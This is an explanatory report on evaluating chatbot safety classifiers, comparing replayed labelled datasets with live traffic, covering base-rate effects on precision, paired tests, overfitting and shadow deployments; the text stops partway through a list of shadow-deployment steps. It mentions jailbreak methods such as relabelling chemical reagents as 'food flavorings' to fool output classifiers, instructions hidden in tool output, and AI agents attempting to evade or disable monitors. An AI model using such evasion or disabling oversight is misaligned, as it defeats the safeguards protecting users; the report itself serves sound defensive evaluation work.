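# Dataset Replay and Live Traffic in the Evaluation of Safety Classifiers

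## Safety classifiers, replayed datasets and live traffic

A safety classifier is a model that scores a prompt, a response or a whole conversation for policy violations and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that run chatbots put these classifiers around the main model because the model's own training to refuse harmful requests can fail. Users get past that training with jailbreaks, ways of prompting that draw out content the model would otherwise refuse. The policy may be broad (hate, violence, sexual content) or narrow (help with chemical weapons). After a flag, the operator may block the message, cut a reply off partway, pass the conversation to a stronger classifier, or only log it.

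Evaluators can measure how often a safety classifier errs in two ways. In dataset replay, or replay for short, they send stored, labelled examples through the classifier as if they were arriving requests. They can also run the classifier on live traffic, the requests that real users are currently sending to the deployed system. The same classifier can look excellent in replay and poor on live traffic even when both evaluations are done correctly.

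### Where the classifier sits and what the threshold does

An input classifier reads the prompt before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system at the AI company Anthropic that uses both. Its output classifier produces a score at every token (a word or piece of a word) that estimates whether the full reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as one score exceeds the threshold.

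Output classifiers can be evaded because they evaluate the reply without the prompt. Attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the reply look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt that led to it. To save compute, a lighter classifier screens all traffic first and passes only suspicious exchanges (about a tenth of traffic, in one version) to the more compute-intensive one.

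The data an evaluator needs depends on where the classifier sits in the system. An evaluator can test an input classifier with prompts alone, but needs replies as well to test an output or exchange classifier. These replies can be stored with the prompts or generated during the test. If they are generated during the test, the result also depends on the model that wrote them.

The threshold turns a continuous score into a yes or no. Lowering it catches more violations but also flags more harmless messages. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to set it. The evaluator picks a target false-alarm rate α, scores a calibration set of harmless prompts, and places the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With α = 5%, one calibration prompt in twenty scores above the threshold. The target rate holds only for traffic that resembles the calibration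 set, and a small set makes the threshold imprecise. In one of the paper's settings, the set has 200 prompts, so with α = 1% only about two of them score above the threshold.

### Four outcomes and the metrics built from them

Every decision falls into one of four boxes. A true positive (TP) is a violating example that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a violating example that it lets through. A false positive (FP) is a harmless example that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless one that it lets through. With N examples in all, the usual metrics are these:

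- Prevalence, the fraction of examples that truly violate the policy: (TP + FN) / N.
- True-positive rate, also called recall, the fraction of violating examples that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN).
- False-positive rate, the fraction of harmless examples that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision, the fraction of flagged examples that truly violate the policy: TP / (TP + FP).
- Flag rate, the fraction of all examples flagged, rightly or wrongly: (TP + FP) / N.

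The true-positive rate is calculated only from violating examples and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so neither changes when an evaluator alters the ratio between the two groups. Precision and the flag rate do change. The flag rate is the only one of the five metrics that needs no labels, because it counts every flag, whether or not it was correct.

Many papers also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violating example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and Tehabsim and colleagues warn that a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks of a given type when the operator allows few false alarms.

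### One replay run, and the same steps on live traffic

A replay run goes like this:

1. The evaluator loads the examples, each with a label (violating or harmless) and a note of its source, meaning the dataset or stream it came from.
2. A script sends each example through the deployed pipeline, in the same format and past the same classifiers that a real request would meet.
3. The script records the score and the decision. With the scores on file, the evaluator can try other thresholds later without running the classifier again.
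4. The evaluator compares each decision with the label and puts it in one of the four boxes.
5. The evaluator adds up the boxes into rates, either source by source or as a pooled metric, which is one figure computed over examples from several sources together. In a pooled metric, the replay rate of a source (how often the script sends its examples) sets how heavily that source counts.

Sharma and colleagues used a run of this kind to choose their input and output thresholds. They picked the combination with the highest true-positive rate on a stored set of jailbreaks, subject to three limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public log of real chats, the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded system. On single-turn WildChat prompts it could be at most 5%, and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful,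 it could rise by at most 5 percentage points. They held out 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. The guarded system refused over 95% of these, compared with 14% for the model alone.

On live traffic, users supply the requests, so there is no dataset to load. The pipeline scores each request and makes a decision as before, whether the operator acts on the decision or, in a shadow deployment, only records it. But step 4 is impossible because real requests arrive without labels to compare the decisions with, so nobody can fill in the four boxes.

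The remaining measures are the flag rate and similar figures, which are informative about false alarms. Sharma and colleagues ran their system on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the difference as not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues later reported a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic for their newer system. The flag rate equals prevalence × true-positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate, so when violations are rare, a very low flag rate means that the false-positive rate is very low too. The flag rate doesn't measure missed violations, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero while missing every violation.

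### What evaluators replay

Curated attack sets are collections of prompts written or generated to get harmful content out of a model. They contain no harmless examples, so they can only measure a classifier's true-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues built theirs by combining ten questions about chemical weapons with known jailbreak techniques, ciphers and translations. They discarded any prompt that didn't get a harmful answer from a model trained only to be helpful. A large attack set can still lack variety. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published set shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so they built a replacement with 850 distinct requests.

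To measure false positives, evaluators want harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. An earlier collection, XSTest, had 250 of these, all written by hand. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the work. An open model with few safety restrictions generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrote each one into five versions meant to sound alarming but be harmless. Three other language models then voted on the rewrites, and those that a majority judged safe were kept. The set has 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 toxic ones to catch systems that accept everything. A hard subset contains the roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused. Cui and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the rewrites were toxic before the vote, about 1.8% of those that passed would be.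 They designed OR-Bench to measure refusals by chatbots, but it also works for classifiers. A false-positive rate on it is deliberately pessimistic, because ordinary users seldom send prompts like these.

Public chat logs come closer to ordinary use. Outside evaluators generally cannot access private conversations, as OpenAI has acknowledged, so they use conversations that users have agreed to publish. To build the best-known log, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to two chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, through the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm a second time that their conversations could be published. Between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from about 204,700 internet addresses. English made up about 53% of turns. The team removed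 names, phone numbers and other personal details before release, so the text evaluators replay differs slightly from what users typed.

WildChat's users are unrepresentative. Zhao and colleagues say that many probably worked in IT, that links on Reddit brought in particular communities, and that the lack of a login may have attracted people with something to hide. At least one of two automatic tools, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation service, flagged 10.46% of user turns as toxic, but both flagged only 3.73%. These figures are tool flags, not human labels. The moderation service alone flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat and 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of real chats, so the apparent prevalence of toxicity depends heavily on who the users are.

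A flag rate on WildChat can serve as a false-positive rate only if nearly everything in WildChat is harmless under the policy in question. That is plausible for a policy on chemical weapons but plainly false for one on sexual content, since sexual material made up 88.5% of the user turns that the moderation service flagged.

A larger edition, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 31, 2025. However, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in the number of daily conversations late in that period and kept only the data from before September 2024.

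### Precision when violations are rare

The stored sets differ from live traffic in one respect that matters even if the classifier behaves identically on both, and that is prevalence. Write π for prevalence, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. Flagged violations make up a fraction π × TPR of all examples and false alarms make up (1 − π) × FPR, so

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

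For example, a classifier with a 90% true-positive rate and a 1% false-positive rate could be tested on 100,000 examples from a balanced replay set, and then on 100,000 from traffic in which one request in a thousand violates the policy.

| | 50% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Violating examples | 50,000 | 100 |
| True positives | 45,000 | 90 |
| Harmless examples | 50,000 | 99,900 |
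| False positives | 500 | 999 |
| Flag rate | 45.5% | 1.1% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. On the balanced set nearly every flag is right, but at 0.1% prevalence eleven flags in twelve are wrong. Catching every violation would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Low prevalence also makes labelling live traffic by hand slow. The ten violations the classifier misses are among 98,911 unflagged requests, so a reviewer would read nearly 10,000 of those requests, on average, to find one.

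*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is an early statement of this problem in computer security. The fallacy is to judge a positive result by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is. For example, if a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does, because staff who see mostly false alarms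 stop responding to alarms at all.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) again warns that precision is misleading when a test set contains a larger share of the rare class than the real world does. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, judged that Axelsson's warning still applied.

The precision of detectors for AI systems also depends on how common attacks are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision was 7.6% when 2% of cases were attacks and a calculated 0.4% when 0.1% were. The choice of harmless cases mattered about as much. At 2% prevalence, precision was 11.7% with only ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% with only difficult ones. An evaluator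 who wants to convert a replay result into a live precision therefore needs the live prevalence and a false-positive rate measured on the kind of harmless requests that users send.

There are three views on whether replay can replace live traffic. Some evaluators believe it can, at least for measuring the classifier itself, because only stored examples come with known labels and allow exactly the same test to be repeated. Others disagree because only real users supply the current mix of requests and change their behaviour in response to the system, and because any stored set is subject to drift (change over time in what users send, how often it is harmful, or what the policy counts as harmful). A third approach combines the two by replaying recently logged conversations from the deployment itself. OpenAI does this before releasing a model, removing the old model's replies and having the candidate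 model write new ones.

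## The case for replay: known labels and repeatable runs

Evaluators who favour replay point out that live traffic contains few violations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 breaks the policy, and an evaluator wants 400 violations to measure recall. A random sample of live traffic would need about 4 million conversations, and people would have to read all of them, including those the classifier did not flag. At a minute each, that would take one reader more than 30 years of full-time work. A stored dataset can supply 400 labelled violations immediately.

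### How many violations are enough

The 95% margin of error on a measured recall p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where n is the number of violating examples. For a recall of 90% and 400 violating examples, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.029, or about 3 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

| Violating examples | Margin at 90% recall | Conversations to read at 1 in 10,000 |
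|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | 1 million |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | 4 million |
| 1,600 | ±1.5 points | 16 million |
| 6,400 | ±0.7 points | 64 million |

Reviewers could save time by reading only the flagged conversations, but that would measure precision, not recall. If they also read conversations that scored just below the threshold, they would find some of the misses. They still wouldn't find a violation that scored near zero, such as a request written in a cipher that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

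OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which is about testing models rather than classifiers, says that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect, and that some are too rare to appear in routine traffic or too serious to risk in deployment. Replaying stored incidents avoids this wait. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors.

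The margins in the table are accurate only if the examples are independent, and stored attacks often aren't. If an evaluator makes 400 prompts by rewording 20 requests 20 times each, a classifier that misses one version of a request will probably miss the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the 400 prompts are equivalent to about 38 independent ones, and the margin grows from 3 points to nearly 10. The attack set that Tehabsim and colleagues replaced, in which every prompt shared one underlying request, is an extreme case.

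### Two classifiers on the same attacks

Evaluators often care less about a classifier's exact recall than about whether a new version beats the old one. Here replay has a statistical advantage, because both versions can process identical examples. Suppose classifier A misses 200 of 2,000 stored attacks and classifier B misses 160:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 1,770 | 30 |
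| A misses | 70 | 130 |

The 1,900 attacks on which the two agree reveal nothing about which is better. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the 100 on which they differ. If A and B were equally good, those 100 would split roughly evenly. They split 70 to 30, so

z = (70 − 30) / √(70 + 30) = 4.0

where z is the number of standard errors between the result and no difference. Equally good classifiers would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries.

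An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the runs as two independent samples would compare a miss rate of 10% with one of 8%:

z = (0.10 − 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000) ≈ 2.2

Chance alone would produce that about 3% of the time. To reach z = 4.0 with separate samples, the evaluator would need about 6,500 attacks for each classifier. Pairing removes the noise that comes from two separate samples containing different numbers of hard attacks.

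An operator can also make a paired comparison without stored data, by running two classifiers side by side in a shadow deployment. Reviewers could save effort by labelling only the conversations on which the two disagree. But at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, collecting 2,000 attacks would take about 20 million conversations. If engineers build a third classifier next month, they can compare it on the same attacks only by replaying stored copies.

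### Choosing between designs on stored jailbreaks

Cunningham and colleagues used stored attacks to choose between designs for their newer system at Anthropic. They compared how well a linear probe and external classifiers could detect harmful exchanges. A linear probe is a weighted sum of internal activations that the protected model already computes as it generates text, so it adds almost no computation. The external classifiers were separate language models. The "small" one came from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" one was about a third of its size.

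The test data were about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team used only exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. A language model graded the replies for harmfulness, so its mistakes could affect the results. An attack counted as a success if it produced a harmful reply and the classifier never flagged the exchange.

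To make the comparison fair, the team set every system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. At that setting:

- The probe beat the extra-small classifier and almost matched the small one.
- A probe that read every layer of the protected model let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.
- Two changes to the probe's training each helped, and together they helped most. One averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens, and the other gave more weight to the tokens that looked most harmful.
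- Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier did much better than either alone. It also did better than combining the two external classifiers, which cost more to run.

A plausible explanation for the last result is that the probe and the small classifier tended to miss different attacks. In the same data, their scores on the attacks correlated less than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The team also tried the probe as the light first screen, with the small classifier as the second stage. This pairing was more robust than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

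Equal refusal rates on WildChat don't guarantee equal rates elsewhere, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule may understate the attackers' success, since it counts a flag anywhere in the reply as a defence, even a late one. Problems like this probably distort the measured success rate more than the ranking of designs. Model testing provides some evidence for this. OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, yet the models with better test scores still tended to do better in production.

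The same research project shows how hard it is to compare designs without a fixed set of attacks. Before the probe work, red-teamers had attacked Anthropic's older system and a newer one with an exchange classifier. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the newer one, about half the rate. With so few vulnerabilities, though, a result at least this favourable to the newer system would occur about one time in four even if the two were equally vulnerable. The systems also guarded different models and received different amounts of red-teaming effort. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference in models mattered much, but replaying the same attacks through both systems would have removed that question.

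### Offline tests as the main evidence

Some developers rely on replay even when they have live results. In *SIRF*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, that sorts user accounts, rather than conversations with an AI system, into risky, borderline and benign. They base their quantitative claims on offline tests and present production results only as corroboration.

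The main test used 1,000 stored accounts, 596 of them risky, to check whether a model classifies better if it first trains on synthetic documents about the platform's rules. Two models started from the same point and trained on the same 40,989 labelled examples, but only one trained on the documents beforehand. The measure was the share of risky accounts a model could catch while at least 95% of its risky verdicts were correct. The model with the extra training caught 71.3% and the other 56.2%, a difference of about 90 accounts.

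Wu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the accounts 1,000 times and comparing the two models on each resample. The 15.1-point gain had a 95% interval of 11.7 to 18.5 points, or about ±3.4. Testing the models on two separate samples of the same size would have given about ±5.4, so pairing narrowed the interval here too.

Stored data also let them test which parts of the extra training helped. They trained more versions on different portions of the extra documents and tested each on the same accounts. The version trained on documents about fraud and general topics, without the platform's rules, scored 55.7%, no better than with no extra training. The version trained on rule descriptions alone scored 64.6%, and the one trained on worked examples of applying the rules scored 69.5%. To run this experiment live, the company would have had to let several inferior models judge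 real accounts, or at least label a fresh sample to test them all on.

The production evidence is positive but hard to use. When the model was applied to account freezing, wrongful penalties fell by about 70%. The company also ran a randomised experiment, in which users whose accounts the new model could release were more active each week than a control group under the old policy. The experiment tested whether sparing innocent users keeps them on the platform, which no replay could do, but it didn't measure how many risky accounts the model missed. Wu and colleagues withheld absolute volumes, thresholds and confidence intervals for compliance reasons, so their reliance on offline results partly reflects what the company was willing to publish.

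### Regression tests and outside checks

A regression test checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Engineers often change classifiers, for example by retraining them, shortening their prompts or reducing the computing time they need. With a stored set, they can rerun the same examples after each change and list every one whose outcome flipped. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that teams without such tests find problems only in production, where one fix can create further failures.

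Wu and colleagues give an example of what a rerun can reveal. To make their classifier faster, they cut the policy text in its prompt from about 10,700 characters to 9,000. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.5% to 83.3%, but the share of risky accounts caught at 95% precision fell from 71.3% to 66.9%. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed this larger drop. The drop calls for some caution, because a few accounts near the threshold can shift this measure, and elsewhere in their study Wu and colleagues declined to draw conclusions from a difference of 6 points.

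Replay also tests a classifier without exposing users to its mistakes. Even a candidate that fails badly on stored attacks or flags every harmless prompt lets no harmful reply through and interrupts nobody. A shadow deployment also avoids wrongful blocks, but the operator has to run an untested system on private conversations. Tests of whole models can carry other risks, since some switch off the usual safeguards. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access. A classifier that only scores stored text can't act on the internet.

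Outsiders can repeat a replay if they have the data. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, makes a similar case for benchmarks, which are fixed question sets with automatic grading. It calls them the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison over time and across companies. This advantage depends on publication, and Xiaohongshu released neither its data nor its model, so nobody outside the company can rerun the SIRF tests.

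Email filtering offers an older model for handling private data. From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared experiments run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included a Spam Track. Its software fed mail to each filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter returned a verdict and a score. The software then revealed the correct label, which the filter could learn from before the next message. The order mattered because a filter given shuffled mail could have learned from later messages before judging earlier ones.

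The organisers released a public collection of about 92,000 messages that anyone could rerun. They also tested filters on private mailboxes. Participants sent in their software and the organisers ran it, so the mail stayed private and every filter processed the same messages. The tests assumed an unusually diligent user who immediately corrected every wrong verdict. The 2006 track added a version with delayed corrections.

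### What a repeatable run requires

A stored dataset doesn't make a test repeatable by itself. In Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which the company published in November, it argues that a claim about safety can be no better than the evaluation that supports it. Ryan reports that the company recommends documenting the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. She also reports its warning that scores can change with seemingly minor choices, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. The post concerns tests of models, but the advice carries over to classifiers. An evaluator who wants to repeat a run needs to record and fix the following:

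- **The data.** This means the exact edition of every dataset, with its labels. "WildChat" alone is ambiguous, because it exists in more than one edition. The written rule behind the labels belongs here as well. In Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers seeking grants, the company asks for a precise statement of what counts as a pass or a fail.
- **The classifier.** If the classifier is a language model, its prompt matters as much as its weights, as the shortened prompt at Xiaohongshu showed.
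- **The threshold.** Each version needs its own. Wu and colleagues fitted thresholds separately for every model, because a score of 0.9 from one model may correspond to a score of 0.7 from another.
- **The pipeline.** Formatting, the order of the classifiers and the rule for combining their scores can all change a decision. So can the maximum length of an example. Cunningham and colleagues cut their stored exchanges to 20,000 tokens, and a classifier might behave differently on the full text.
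- **The protected model.** Besides writing any fresh replies, it supplies the activations that a probe reads. Replacing it can therefore change the result even when the replies are stored.

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmful reply in one run and a refusal in the next. The simplest remedy is to store the replies along with the prompts. If the test has to generate new replies, the evaluator can fix the random seed or make the model always choose the most likely token. Small numerical differences between machines can still change a reply, so the evaluator should run the test several times and report how much the results vary.

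Repeated runs are no substitute for more examples. Ten passes over 400 attacks produce 4,000 decisions but still test only 400 attacks. The extra passes average out the randomness in the replies, but they do not reduce the uncertainty about whether those 400 attacks represent others. That uncertainty remains even when everything is fixed and the classifier scores 90% on every run, so the margin of about 3 points still applies. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends reporting statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise.

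### Overfitting a reused test set

Because replay runs are repeatable, developers can test many versions on the same examples and keep the best one, but this partly selects for luck. Suppose a team tries 20 classifiers, each with a true recall of 90%, on 400 attacks. If the classifiers' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 92.8% on average, although it is no better than the rest. The score inflation is smaller in practice because variants of one classifier tend to miss the same attacks. But it grows as the team tries more versions, and it grows faster if engineers write fixes for individual misses.

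Cunningham and colleagues are open to this objection. When they averaged the scores of two classifiers, they chose the weights that let the fewest attacks through on the test set itself. They reply that equal weights would have been nearly as good for the best pair, the probe and the small classifier. That is a convincing defense of the weights, since picking equal weights requires no test data and a single adjustable number gives little room for overfitting on 7,000 exchanges. It doesn't cover their other comparisons on stored jailbreaks, such as which layers the probe should read and how to train it.

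Wu and colleagues had a similar problem because they set their thresholds on the same 1,000 accounts that they used to report results. They call this optimistic and checked it on a second set of 4,638 accounts with a different mix of risks. With the thresholds unchanged, 95.7% of the model's risky verdicts were correct, so the thresholds still worked. The new model beat the old one again, but by a much smaller margin. The second set therefore supports the claim that the extra training helps, but it leaves doubt about whether the gain would be 15 points on other mixes of accounts.

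The usual protection against tuning to the test data is to keep a separate set that developers don't see and to score classifiers on it rarely. The private mailboxes in the TREC Spam Track worked this way, since participants couldn't tune their filters to mail they had never read. New attacks serve the same purpose. After using stored exchanges to choose a design, Cunningham and colleagues gave the finished system to red-teamers, who spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability. Tuning on the stored exchanges couldn't have inflated that result, because the red-teamers' attempts were new.

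## The case for live traffic: real users and their reactions

Red-teamers can write new attacks, but they can't reproduce the ordinary requests that make up nearly all of a chatbot's traffic. Evaluators who favour live measurement argue that these requests cause most false alarms and that nobody can list them in advance. They also point out that users react when a classifier blocks them. A stored example stays the same whatever the classifier decides, so replay can't measure their reactions.

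### What a stored set leaves out

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at the ride-hailing company Uber that checks the input and output of customer-facing AI agents (models that act through software tools). It blocks attacks and, if the operator wants, requests outside the agent's job. To draft the list of permitted requests, the team had a language model read the agent's code, tools and product requirements. They then ran the classifier on production traffic without enforcing its decisions, and added legitimate requests that were missing from the draft. A replay set based on the same code and requirements would probably have had the same gaps.

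The choice of harmless requests can greatly change the result. The Uber team tested candidate models on three samples of harmless traffic: the most frequent requests, a random selection and a more extensive set. One small model wrongly blocked 51% of the most frequent requests, 33% of the random selection and 47% of the more extensive set. The model they chose wrongly blocked at most 1% of each sample.

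The makers of a stored set also determine what share of its messages the classifier should block. In the main part of PAGE, Pal and colleagues' benchmark, that share is 43%, which is convenient for testing but doesn't measure how often customers send such messages.

Public chat logs contain real requests, but from particular groups of users. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that people came to LMSYS-Chat-1M to compare models, so their conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases than those in WildChat. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* links a late surge in WildChat conversations to templated messages that look like automated use. Removing the obvious templates shrank the spikes by more than half, but the number of conversations remained abnormally high. A false positive rate measured by replaying that period would therefore partly reflect what appears to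 be automated traffic.

Stored prompts often lack context such as the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the model, which can determine whether a request is acceptable. A request to book a hotel is routine for a travel agent but out of scope for a banking agent, so without the system prompt it may have no correct label. Pal and colleagues made 288 test cases by assigning one agent's valid requests to another. Their classifier caught 57.3% of out-of-scope messages when given only a general description of each agent, and 93.5% when given a refined list of permitted requests.

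Tool output is another common omission. Agents read emails, files and web pages, and attackers can hide instructions in them. PAGE borrows its agents from an existing benchmark but doesn't run their tools, so it can't test for such attacks. Attachments and links cause a similar problem. Some WildChat users asked the chatbot to read web pages it couldn't open, according to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025). A newer system might fetch the page, and its classifier would then have to evaluate text that the log doesn't contain.

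Long conversations are hard to store and label because the violation may be spread over many turns. Snowflake, a data company that has built a detector for dangerous activity by AI agents, says the evidence may lie in the request, the agent's plan, several tool calls and their final effect. Evaluators sometimes shorten such material, as Cunningham and colleagues did with their stored jailbreaks.

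Stored datasets contain few examples in minority languages, partly because evaluators need speakers to write and label them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier sold by the security company Sangfor. Between April and June 2026, the company dealt with 15 kinds of threat that the version then in production had missed in customers' traffic. Automated retraining fixed 14 of them. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and Sangfor handed that one to human specialists. One case is weak evidence about languages in general, but all 15 threats came from live traffic.

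Finally, replay can miss faults in the serving pipeline, such as timeouts, dropped messages and replies the software can't parse. If the pipeline fails on 2% of requests and lets them through, a classifier with 90% recall in replay has about 88% in practice. If the software records a failed check as "harmless", the operator may not notice the fault. Snowflake says that, for this reason, its detector logs dropped inputs, empty responses and parser errors as failures.

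*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a false alarm that offline tests had missed. The paper's system monitors an AI agent's output for signs of fabricated content. In offline tests it caught all six failures and raised no alarm on four harmless cases. On its first production run, with enforcement off, a rule against repetitive text flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared. The error would have recurred daily. The developers fixed it that day, and the fix did not change the offline score. A perfect score on four harmless cases is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 53%. A larger stored set would have caught the error only if someone had thought to include star ratings.

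### What users do after a block

A user whose message the classifier blocks may send it again, rephrase it or leave. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of the chat filter on a gaming platform, found that some users restated blocked content in a changed form. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, users escalate or stop interacting. Evaluators use the term "feedback" for this effect of a system's decisions on its later input.

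Feedback can make a recall figure misleading. Suppose 100 users each want something that the policy forbids, the classifier catches 90% of attempts, and users try up to five times before giving up. If the attempts are independent, the results look like this:

| | One attempt each (replay) | Up to five attempts (live) |
|---|---|---|
| Violating requests | 100 | about 410 |
| Blocked | 90 | about 369 |
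| Let through | 10 | about 41 |
| Recall per request | 90% | 90% |
| Users who succeed | 10% | 41% |

Recall is identical in both columns, yet four times as many users succeed. The number of violating requests also quadruples, so prevalence depends partly on whether the classifier is blocking anyone. Real attempts aren't independent, so the example is too pessimistic if the classifier usually catches rephrased versions of a request it has already caught, and too optimistic if users learn from each block. An evaluator has to follow users across requests to find out.

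Harmless users react to blocks too. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate an AI system's replies over 18 interactions. Participants preferred correct answers to fabricated ones, and fabricated ones to refusals, even though they recognised the fabrications as less accurate. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. The system refused for lack of knowledge, so the results apply to safety blocks only by analogy. Still, they suggest that the harm from a false positive depends on how many others the user has met, whereas a false-positive rate counts every false positive equally.

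There is evidence that refusals matter less than this in ordinary use. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in the two chat logs that Liu and colleagues studied, and they were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among the rest. This suggests that users mostly complain about poor answers. But a complaint requires another message, so the analysis misses anyone who left after a refusal. *User Misconceptions* raises the same problem with WildChat, where users whose requests visibly failed may have stopped coming back.

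*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) measured how Facebook users responded to moderation, using live data on 412 million comments that a classifier had scored for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments from the default view if they scored above one threshold, and deleted them and warned their authors if they scored above a higher one. The study used regression discontinuity because a randomised experiment would have meant deliberately leaving harmful comments up. It compared comments that scored just above a threshold with comments just below it, which were nearly alike but usually received different treatment.

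After a comment was deleted, its author had fewer comments hidden or deleted. So did other people in the same thread, if it had 20 comments or fewer. Authors also posted less for a while, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted after their activity recovered. Hiding comments had small, statistically insignificant effects. On Facebook, deleting comments seems to have reduced violations, the opposite of what happens in the five-attempt example.

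It is unclear whether this would hold for a chatbot, where users have no audience and may want the forbidden answer for its own sake. The study also measured rule-breaking by how often Facebook's own systems intervened, which would also have fallen if some users had learned to avoid detection. The comparison applies only to borderline comments, since obvious violations score far above the threshold. Even so, the study measured an effect that precision and recall do not measure.

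Evaluators can partly imitate user feedback offline. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a language model plays a user who asks again after a refusal, making a harmless purpose clearer. The benchmark creates 1,866 different conversation flows for each initial query, and other evaluators can repeat the test. But when the model re-asks in this way, it must not complain and must end every message with a question, while real users can complain, change the subject or close the window.

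### How a shadow deployment works

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) calls a shadow deployment the usual first step in deploying a new model. It typically goes like this:

1. The operator sends the candidate classifier a copy of each live request, or of a random sample, with its system prompt, earlier turns and tool output.
2. The existing system answers the user as usual. If the candidate evaluates replies, it scores a copy of the reply as well.
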